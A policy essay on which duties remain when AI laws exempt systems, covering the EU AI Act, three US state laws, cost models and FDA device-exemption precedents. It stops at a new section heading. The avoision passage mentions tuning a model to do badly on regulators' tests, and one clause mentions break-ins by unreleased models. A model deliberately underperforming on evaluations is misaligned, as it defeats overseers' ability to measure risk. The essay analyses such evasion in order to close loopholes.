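# Minimal safety obligations for AI systems exempted from regulation

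## How AI laws exempt systems, and what still applies to them

Suppose a start-up trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and sells access to it in California and France. California's law on advanced AI starts at 10^26 operations, so it doesn't require the start-up to do anything, not even report a disaster its model helped cause. The European Union's AI Act presumes that the same model carries "systemic risk" and requires the start-up to test it, secure it and report serious incidents. What should a developer still have to do when a law like California's exempts it?

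Governments exempt AI systems to spare small firms paperwork, avoid interfering with research, stay out of military matters and encourage people to share software. An exemption is any rule that frees a system or developer from some or all of the duties in a law. A residual duty is one that still applies after an exemption, and the residual duties that no exemption removes make up the regulatory floor. Most of the examples come from the EU's AI Act and three US state laws. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that EU lawmakers amended in July 2026, covers nearly every kind of AI. The state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, cover only the largest models.

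### Basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI product. A system is the working product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. Some models do one thing, but what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many systems. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run.

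Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers favor it as a threshold for regulation because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it measures danger only indirectly.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the full definitions of the Act's other key terms. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under their own name, for money or free. The deployer is whoever uses a system professionally. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a free release can count. Putting into service, which applies only to systems, means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to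 use it oneself in the EU for its intended purpose.

### Five kinds of exemption

Some activities fall outside a law's scope. For example, Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people who use AI systems for purely private purposes from deployers' duties.

Some exemptions depend on numerical thresholds. The state laws set thresholds for training compute and annual revenue, and the AI Act uses compute to decide which general-purpose models have the heaviest duties.

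Lawmakers can also exempt a category of product, licence or institution that the law would otherwise cover. AI safety components in cars and trains can be high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly all of the Act and leaves them to vehicle and rail law. The provisions that still apply mostly oblige the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

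Under a self-assessment rule, the developer applies the legal test to its own system and acts on the result. The main example, Article 6(3) of the AI Act, lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive field.

Finally, an authority or legislature can waive or postpone a duty. Article 46 of the AI Act allows a national authority to let a high-risk system onto the market before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. A deferral, by contrast, applies to everyone until the new date, and companies do not have to apply or give reasons.

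### The EU AI Act, exemption by exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems from the whole Act if they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a firm that sells the same navigation software to an army and to farmers must still follow the Act when it sells to the farmers.

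Article 2(6) also exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, from all of the Act's obligations if their developers built them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. Universities and companies can both rely on this exemption, but they would lose it by giving the system a second purpose, such as offering a protein-design model to paying customers.

Article 2(8) is the research exemption that matters most to AI companies. It covers all research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, regardless of what the developer plans to do with it later. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The developer must still obey other EU law, such as the data protection rules, and the exemption does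 not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exemption ends on release, or earlier for a system if the company starts using it for its intended purpose, which counts as putting it into service. The Act has no equivalent rule for a model that stays in-house, and the break-ins by unreleased models in 2026 have led to a dispute over how far Article 2(8) extends.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that a developer releases under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover most of the Act's duties, including the prohibitions in Article 5, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties in Article 50. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine and to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for the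 Linux Foundation's European arm, concludes that the exemption helps only systems with minimal or no risk, which have no duties to escape. This is very nearly right, but the exemption does lift one duty from such systems, the general obligation in Article 4 to support AI literacy among staff.

The rules that still apply to exempt systems have expanded. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems built for the purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant modification, if the provider has not added reasonable safeguards. An open-source licence therefore does not exempt the developer of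 an image generator from this design duty.

Open-source general-purpose models get a different and more useful exemption. Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under Article 53(1):

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- to give information to firms that build the model into their systems;
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training content.

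Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Article 54(6) also exempts such providers from appointing a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3).

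These two concessions weaken the cooperation duty. A provider that doesn't have to keep a technical file may have little to hand over when the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, requests information, and a provider abroad may have nobody in the EU for the office to contact.

A model with downloadable weights is exempt only if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, so an open-weight model whose licence forbids certain uses probably does not qualify. Osborne also cites a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a developer who charges for the model should not benefit from the exemption.

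A model loses the open-source exemption entirely if it poses systemic risk, which is presumed when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 25 models above that threshold by February 2025. Providers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. Providers of models below it have none of these duties, only those in Article 53, minus any that the open-source exemption removes. This leaves a gap in the minimum obligations, because the chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require anyone to report an incident involving a model below the threshold.

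The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is harmless, but it must still notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission decides.

Providers have more freedom under Article 6(3). Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, among them hiring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and treats systems for those uses as high-risk. A provider may conclude that its own system is an exception because it poses no significant risk of harm. One of four conditions must hold:

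- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that copies job applications into a standard form might qualify for an exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

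The exemption comes with conditions that the open-source and research exemptions lack. Before release, the provider must write down its assessment and register itself and the system in a public EU database. Lawmakers disputed the registration requirement in 2026 but kept it. The provider must also show the assessment to national authorities on request. No authority has to approve the conclusion beforehand, so without registration a regulator would have no list of the companies that had decided the high-risk rules did not apply to them.

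The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, but the July 2026 amendments postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The prohibitions, the transparency duties of Article 50 and the rules for general-purpose models already apply, although providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

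Postponement also has a lasting effect because, under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned can stay outside the high-risk rules for good, unless the firm intended it for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. The sixteen-month delay therefore allows more products to qualify for a permanent exemption.

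### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law divides developers into three groups.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a first training run and 3 × 10^25 on further training has exceeded the threshold. A company that adds a little training to someone else's open-weight model apparently has not exceeded it, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer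 itself used or intends to use.

Frontier developers of any size must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a new model, including its release date, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and let employees raise safety concerns. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

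A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The statute's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million still has legal duties to publish and report, but the state cannot use those penalties to enforce them.

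The statute imposes no duties below 10^26 operations. Its one sentence on incidents with smaller models encourages frontier developers to report them but does not require it, and does not apply to companies that have only ever trained smaller models. The exclusion of models below the compute threshold was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with the removal of the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation who counts as a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

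In the statute's opening findings, lawmakers wrote of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and reserves the main civil penalties for large developers, as California's law does. Unlike California's law, it does not encourage reporting of incidents with smaller models.

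New York's law adds an exemption that California's lacks. *§ 1426. Exceptions* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, from the whole law, along with accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. New York's exemption depends on the institution, whereas the EU's science exemption depends on the system's purpose. A private laboratory doing the same research is therefore not exempt, while a university running a model above 10^26 operations for research has no duties under the law, not even to report an incident.

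Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's in substance, and the law likewise encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three statutes now amount to a "de facto national compliance standard". If so, the gap they leave is also national, because all three exclude developers below 10^26 operations.

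The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from 2026, would widen the exemption. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) explains that the draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could then train one of the largest models in the world and owe none of the draft's duties on frontier developers. Under the state laws, it would at least have to report a critical safety incident.

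The table lists each exemption and the duties that remain under the same law. Other laws, such as those on data protection or fraud, apply in every case.

| Exemption | Who benefits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| EU Art. 2(3): military and national security | Anyone marketing or using a system exclusively for those purposes | Nothing |
| EU Art. 2(6): scientific research | Developers of systems and models whose sole purpose is science | Nothing |
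| EU Art. 2(8): work before release | Any developer, until it places the model or system on the market or puts the system into service | Rules on real-world testing |
| EU Art. 2(12): open-source systems | Developers using a free and open-source licence | Prohibitions; high-risk rules; Article 50 transparency |
| EU Arts. 53(2) and 54(6): open-source general-purpose models | Providers of such models without systemic risk | Copyright policy; training summary; cooperation with authorities |
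| EU Art. 51: below 10^25 operations | Providers of smaller general-purpose models | Article 53 duties; no duty to evaluate the model or report incidents |
| EU Art. 6(3): self-assessed as not high-risk | Providers of systems for sensitive uses | Written assessment; registration; disclosure on request; prohibitions and Article 50 |
| EU deferral to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Prohibitions; Article 50; general-purpose model rules |
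| State laws: below 10^26 operations | All developers under the line | Nothing |
| State laws: revenue of $500 million or less | Smaller frontier developers | Transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements; employee protections in California and Illinois |
| New York § 1426 | Universities doing academic research; Empire AI | Nothing |

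## The case for and against keeping duties on exempt systems

Four of the exemptions in the table above leave developers with no duties under the law that exempts them. Even a sensible exemption can go too far by removing every duty. The case for keeping minimum duties starts from the possibility that lawmakers exempted the wrong systems.

### Finding out that an exemption was a mistake

Lawmakers who exempt a kind of system are predicting that it won't do enough harm to justify the cost of regulating it. They may base this on its training compute, its purpose, its licence or the developer's own opinion, and any of these can mislead. A model trained with little compute may be dangerous, and a provider may misjudge its own hiring tool. Incidents would normally reveal the mistake. But if the exemption also lifts every duty to keep records and report, the authority hears of incidents only by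 chance and can't tell from its files whether exempt systems are harmless.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support the amendments to the AI Act, proposed that providers who judge their systems not to be high-risk should no longer have to register them. It called the burden unjustified "because these AI systems do not pose significant risk". This reasoning is circular, because the main evidence for that claim is the providers' own judgment, which the register helps authorities to check. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies opposed the change because it would weaken accountability and public trust, and lawmakers kept the register.

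Autonomous AI makes predictions of risk less reliable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators have always counted on people to foresee and control the risks of their activities. An AI agent chooses its own means to the goal its user sets, and it can recruit other AI systems and make payments, so it may surprise even its developer. The paper is about regulated firms, but an exemption depends even more on foresight, because little else protects the public if the forecast is wrong. However, the paper also concludes that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk. Minimal duties to keep records and file reports help people learn from the first accident but do not prevent it.

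Incident reports have an advantage over rules written in advance because they can alert regulators to dangers that nobody had thought to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared for Governor Newsom, points out that regulators can define an incident by the damage done, such as loss of life or property, without listing every possible cause.

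Other laws already require reports of some AI incidents, but they leave others uncovered. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a reporting channel borrowed from another field still covers only the events it was set up for. An AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however severe it is.

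### Harm to third parties

An exemption saves the developer money, but if it turns out to be a mistake, other people may be harmed. Reed and colleagues describe the "recipient" at the end of the AI supply chain, who experiences what a system does but had no part in producing it. The California report makes a related point by contrasting AI with seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

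This argument supports duties to keep records that help an injured person find out which system was involved and who made it. Without such records, a right to sue may be of little use. The argument doesn't show that every exempt developer should face the full regime.

### Avoision

Some firms will also rearrange their business to qualify for an exemption. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They sort it by whether a firm is trying to escape the law's scope, the duties that an exemption lifts, or a heavily regulated category.

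Companies can escape a law by changing their products to fall outside its scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. In the same way, an AI firm might add a person who approves whatever the software recommends, then argue that the product is no longer autonomous enough to be an AI system.

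Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in international whaling rules, and a company could similarly label commercial AI work as research and let the resulting data or models end up in its products. It could also claim the open-source exemption while withholding documentation or choosing a restrictive licence, which is called open-washing. Daniel Castro's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* criticises the Act as too burdensome, but also calls its science exemption a loophole because firms can use openly licensed academic models commercially.

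Companies can exploit regulatory categories, as Chrysler did with a 2001 vehicle. It designed the vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules than a passenger car. Imported light trucks were taxed, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to turn them back into trucks. Under the AI Act, a developer could use a model above the 10^25 threshold to train a smaller one below it (distillation). It could also spread training across so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute, or tune a model to do badly on the tests that regulators use.

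The claims that firms will exploit the exemptions are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision (conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion) of the AI Act so far, several of their precedents come from outside the EU, and courts have yet to interpret the Act. They propose clearer definitions, technical standards and independent risk assessments. Minimal duties on exempt systems would not remove the motive to seek an exemption, since an exempt firm would still avoid most of the cost of compliance. But they could make misuse easier to detect. If developers had to name the exemption they relied on, for instance, an authority could notice that a "research" system had paying customers.

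### The economics of small-business exemptions

The strongest economic argument for exemptions is that complying with a rule has fixed costs. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), observes that a firm must learn what a rule requires, design forms and train staff whether it has five employees or five hundred. He cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. The benefits of regulating a firm, by contrast, grow with the amount of activity the rule covers.

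In his simplest model, complying with a rule costs a fixed amount *F* plus *a* for each unit of size *s*, and produces a benefit of *b* per unit. Regulating a firm costs more than it is worth when

*F* + *a* × *s* > *b* × *s*, or equivalently *s* < *F* / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose a safety regime has a fixed cost of €10,000 and its benefit exceeds its variable cost by €2 per user. Exempting developers with fewer than 5,000 users is then efficient. If a simple reporting duty has a fixed cost of €100 and achieves a tenth as much, or €0.20 per user, it is worth imposing on any developer with more than 500 users. The same reasoning therefore supports exempting a developer with 2,000 users from the full regime but keeping the reporting duty. Bradford calls such a graduated system tiering and adds that some firms will be too small even for the lightest tier.

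Another law professor, Richard Pierce, objects that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation aims to prevent. Bradford replies that this would lower the efficient threshold but not eliminate it, because the benefit of regulating a firm still shrinks towards zero as firms get smaller, while the fixed cost does not. His reply depends on a measure of size that tracks the harm a firm could cause. AI laws often use revenue or training compute, but a two-person team with no revenue can release a model that a million people download.

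Thresholds also give firms a reason to stay just below them when crossing brings a large cost, an effect economists call bunching. Bradford cites a 2000 study by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, who found that US air quality rules encouraged the growth of small, relatively dirty plants that the rules did not cover. This shows activity moving to unregulated plants, though not necessarily to plants just under a threshold. A floor would do little to stop bunching because it only slightly reduces the added cost of crossing the threshold. Intermediate tiers would do more to reduce it.

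### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there are 1,000 exempt developers, and the full high-risk regime would cost each €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite. A regulatory floor costs each developer €2,000 a year, mostly in staff time. Each developer has a 0.5% chance per year of an incident that costs €30,000 to investigate and report.

| | Per developer | 1,000 developers |
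|---|---|---|
| Full regime | €400,000 | €400 million |
| Floor: standing cost per year | €2,000 | €2 million |
| Floor: expected cost of reports per year | €150 | €150,000 |
| Floor: total per year | €2,150 | €2.15 million |

The floor costs about half of one percent as much as the full regime, but the €400,000 figure is disputed. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Benjamin Mueller gave it as the most that a small or mid-sized firm would pay for one high-risk system and attributed it to the EU's own impact assessment. The underlying numbers came from a supporting study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two partners, and CEPS disowned the total. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS explained that the study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality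 management system, a firm's internal procedures for keeping its products up to standard, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the two highest numbers together. Only firms that provide high-risk systems and have no such procedures would pay the full amount.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended his figure on the grounds that it included the cost of a quality system. Commission staff answered that most AI companies already had one. The Commission estimates about €10,000 for firms that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Critics have given higher estimates than Mueller's. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000.

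The saving depends heavily on which estimate is used. At €10,000 per developer, the full regime costs €10 million. If firms pay that amount only once, five years of the floor would cost more, at €10.75 million. To save money, the floor would then have to cost less than the example assumes. That is possible, since the Commission estimates that registering an exempt system costs about €100, or two and a half hours of work.

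The 1,000 developers would together file about five reports a year, so each report would cost the group about €430,000. The floor is worthwhile if the average report prevents at least that much harm. A report about a flaw that many models share might prevent that much, and the California report notes that techniques for defeating one language model's safeguards often work on others.

A duty whose cost grows with use changes the result. Suppose the floor also requires developers to log every request, at a tenth of a cent per request. If 990 developers each handle one million requests a year and the other ten each handle one billion, logging costs €1,000 a year for each of the 990 and €1 million for each of the ten. The floor's total cost rises from €2.15 million to €13.14 million. Each of the ten pays more than twice the upper estimate for the full regime, even if it gives its product away.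 Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the amount of data a developer must store or by requiring developers to log only a sample of requests.

### Tests for a residual duty

These arguments suggest five tests for deciding whether a duty should survive an exemption.

- It is cheap when nothing goes wrong. Every exempt developer pays the standing cost, but few will ever have an incident. A short declaration passes this test, and a quality management system fails it.
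- Nobody could reconstruct the information later. An authority can commission a risk assessment after an accident, but it cannot recover logs that a firm never kept.
- The information could change what the authority does. A report of a death might lead it to reconsider an exemption, whereas a count of staff training sessions probably would not.
- The developer can comply without waiting for approval. A permit requirement would bring back the delay that the exemption removed.
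- The duty is within the developer's power. Reed and colleagues cite the argument of Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability requires knowledge and control at the same time. A developer who publishes a model's weights can describe how it trained the model but cannot watch what strangers do with their copies.

A duty may pass some tests and fail others. For example, detailed usage logs cannot be recreated later, but keeping them can be expensive even if nothing goes wrong. Product-safety and cybersecurity laws already include duties that pass most of the tests.

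### Objections

Legal uncertainty is itself a fixed cost. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, reports that one small legal technology firm faces about 1,000 pages of applicable rules. Reading them once at 20 pages an hour would take 50 hours and cost €2,000 at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour, as much as complying with the floor for a year in the example. A firm would have to do much of that reading even without a floor, to learn whether it was exempt, but a vague residual duty adds to the uncertainty.

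As first enacted, the AI Act included one such duty. Article 4 required every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of their systems, to ensure that staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. In a Commission survey of companies that had volunteered to comply with parts of the Act early, 54% of respondents said that uncertainty about this duty had cost them extra, although they were already training their staff. About a sixth put the cost at up to €50,000 a year. The survey drew only 44 responses, nearly half from companies with more than 750 employees. The Commission assumed a much lower average of up to €1,000 per company, which still came to about €223 million a year across the EU. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh them.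 That is a fair criticism of the total, but the duty's wording was still too vague. A residual duty should specify an act, such as sending a named office a contact address, so that a developer can tell when it has complied.

Castro argues that complex rules will deter open-source projects that depend on scattered volunteers without a company behind them. Fabian Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), defends leaving minimal-risk uses such as spam filters and video games alone, since regulating them would cost far more than it achieved and would use up enforcement resources. Both are largely right about standing duties. A hobbyist will not spend €2,000 a year to share a free model, and a university laboratory with 50 prototypes should not have to fill in 50 forms. Lawmakers could let an institution file one declaration for all its projects and ask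 volunteers only to report serious harm they learn of. Even that duty might deter some people if it came with heavy penalties or required a €30,000 investigation, so a volunteer's report should be a short notice that leaves the investigation to the authority.

Another objection is that, in the United States, a law that compels disclosure may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to the California report, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. This favours duties to state what happened and when, which system was involved and who made it. A duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous one's own model is would be easier to challenge.

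Others fear that minimal duties will not stay minimal. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, reports that a 10% increase in an industry's regulatory restrictions is associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no similar change among large ones. The association is stronger after several years of growth in regulation. This is a correlation and concerns regulation in general, but the worry is reasonable. The EU's 2026 amendments added prohibitions that open-source developers must also obey, although they postponed the high-risk rules. To prevent gradual growth, a legislature could list all the residual duties in the statute, limit the hours they may take, and require a new vote to extend the list.

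Finally, regulators may be unable to use the reports they receive. The California report warns that reporting systems can be costly to run, that authorities must weigh the reliability of reports against the work of processing them, and that fragmented systems cause fatigue. The Commission's paper shows that many EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, and that many reported shortages of money and skilled staff. Five reports a year from 1,000 developers should not overwhelm anyone, but if nobody reads them, the €2.15 million is wasted. Lawmakers could delay the duty to report until a named office has the staff to respond. In the meantime, developers should still keep records of serious incidents, because the office will not be able to recreate them later.

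## Duties that product-safety law keeps on exempt products

For decades, US regulators have exempted medical devices and small workplaces from parts of safety law, but seldom from all of it. Their experience is also the best evidence of how firms treat the duties that remain. Many firms ignore them, and small firms do so most often.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into class I (low risk, such as bandages), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). The maker of a class II device normally files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from this step, according to FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. The agency is still adding exemptions, including 14 product codes for clinical toxicology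 tests in October 2026.

An exempt device must still meet every other requirement unless the regulation for its type expressly lifts it. MedDeviceGuide's *510(k)-Exempt in 2026*, a commercial compliance guide, lists what the manufacturer still has to do:

- register its premises and list the device with the FDA;
- follow the quality-system rules, unless a separate exemption applies;
- report adverse events, which include deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions;
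- comply with the rules on corrections and removals;
- label the device, including with a unique identifier;
- keep records and complaint files.

The exemption covers only devices whose characteristics are already present, or reasonably foreseeable, in commercial products of the same type. A manufacturer whose device has other characteristics must file a notification.

Some class I devices, including laboratory microscopes and tissue-processing equipment, are also exempt from most of the quality-system rules, which govern how a manufacturer designs and makes its products. The FDA rebuilt those rules around an international standard on 2 February 2026, and FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality Management System Regulation Technical Amendments* (2025) rewrote the exemptions for 162 class I device types to match. Nearly all the old exemptions kept two sections in force, one on general record-keeping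 and one on complaint files. The new ones keep only section 820.35, which covers both. The FDA calls the change editorial, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) confirms that exempt manufacturers must still keep complaint files.

*Control of records*, section 820.35 in eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a manufacturer to record how it reviewed and investigated any complaint that a device may have failed to meet its specifications. If it has already investigated a similar complaint, it can instead record why it is not investigating again. For the more serious complaints, the record must include the device's name and any identifier, the date, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the complaint, any corrective action and any reply. A firm that receives no complaints has almost nothing to do under this rule.

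However, an exemption can weaken the duties that remain. A class I device exempt from the quality-system rules is also exempt from carrying a unique device identifier, so its complaint file may contain no code linking a fault to a particular batch.

Even the reporting duty can be waived. When an FDA advisory panel recommends putting a device in class I, it must also recommend whether to exempt the device from registration, record-keeping and reporting, or the manufacturing rules. The FDA can therefore remove most of the minimum duties for one type of device at a time, after expert advice.

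Experimental medical devices are the closest parallel to AI models under the EU's research exemption. US rules on clinical studies aim to "maintain optimum freedom for scientific investigators", and an approved investigational device exemption lifts many duties, including registration, premarket approval and the ordinary rules on records and reports. The sponsor still needs approval for the study, although the rules treat some lower-risk studies as approved if they meet set conditions. The sponsor must also follow the design and development controls, where they apply, and has separate duties to report unexpected harm to patients. Under Article 2(8) of the AI Act, a company testing an unreleased model in Europe needs no approval and has no such duty to report.

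### How reports ended an exemption

The FDA put surgical staplers in class I in 1988 and exempted them from premarket notification a year later, because surgeons had used them for many years and general rules seemed sufficient. These staplers cut and seal tissue inside the body, so a misfire can cause massive bleeding.

Manufacturers of exempt surgical staplers still had to report adverse events. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, announced in *Statement from Jeffrey Shuren, M.D., J.D* (2019) that the agency had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers and staples between January 2011 and March 2018, including more than 32,000 malfunctions, more than 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths. He proposed moving the staplers to class II. An advisory panel agreed unanimously, and the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021)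 ended the exemption in October 2021. Manufacturers now have to submit staplers for review and test their performance, sterility and ease of use.

The reports did lead the FDA to end the exemption, but only after 32 years, and another exemption may have caused part of the delay. According to KFF Health News, the FDA had let makers of about 100 kinds of device send many reports in summary form to an internal database instead of the public one. Makers still had to report deaths to the public database.

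KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reported that the FDA kept more than 56,000 of the nearly 110,000 stapler malfunctions from 2011 to 2018 out of public view. In 2016, the public database showed fewer than 100 stapler injuries, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 reports. Before publishing a survey of stapler problems in 2013, the surgeon Doug Kwazneski searched the public data for them and found nothing. The FDA closed the hidden reporting programme in 2019 and published the backlog, which Lupkin (2019) put at 5.7 million incidents over two decades.

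The FDA had the summaries, so secrecy cannot fully explain why it did not act sooner. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, was surprised that the agency had not acted long before. The reports were also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations had gone well, as some commenters pointed out when the FDA proposed the change. Still, a surgeon or hospital could have pressed the agency to act if they had seen the figures. An authority that collects reports about exempt AI systems could make such pressure possible by publishing at least the number of reports for each product.

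### Late reports

A device manufacturer has 30 days to report an adverse event after learning of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study by US researchers of 4.4 million reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. The study compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

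| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The summary's figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline appears to include reports with unusable dates. Among reports with valid dates, about 600,000 (16%) were late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

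Among reports with valid dates, 6.9% were late for low-risk (class I) devices, compared with 22.4% for high-risk (class III) devices. This is mildly encouraging for residual duties, since most class I devices are exempt from premarket review. It suggests that a light regime does not by itself make manufacturers careless about deadlines. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so a regulator could have fixed much of the problem by pursuing a few firms. The study could not count events that nobody reported, and it relied on dates that the manufacturers supplied. Estimating how many events go unreported requires a second source of data, which research on workplace injuries has.

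### Small workplaces

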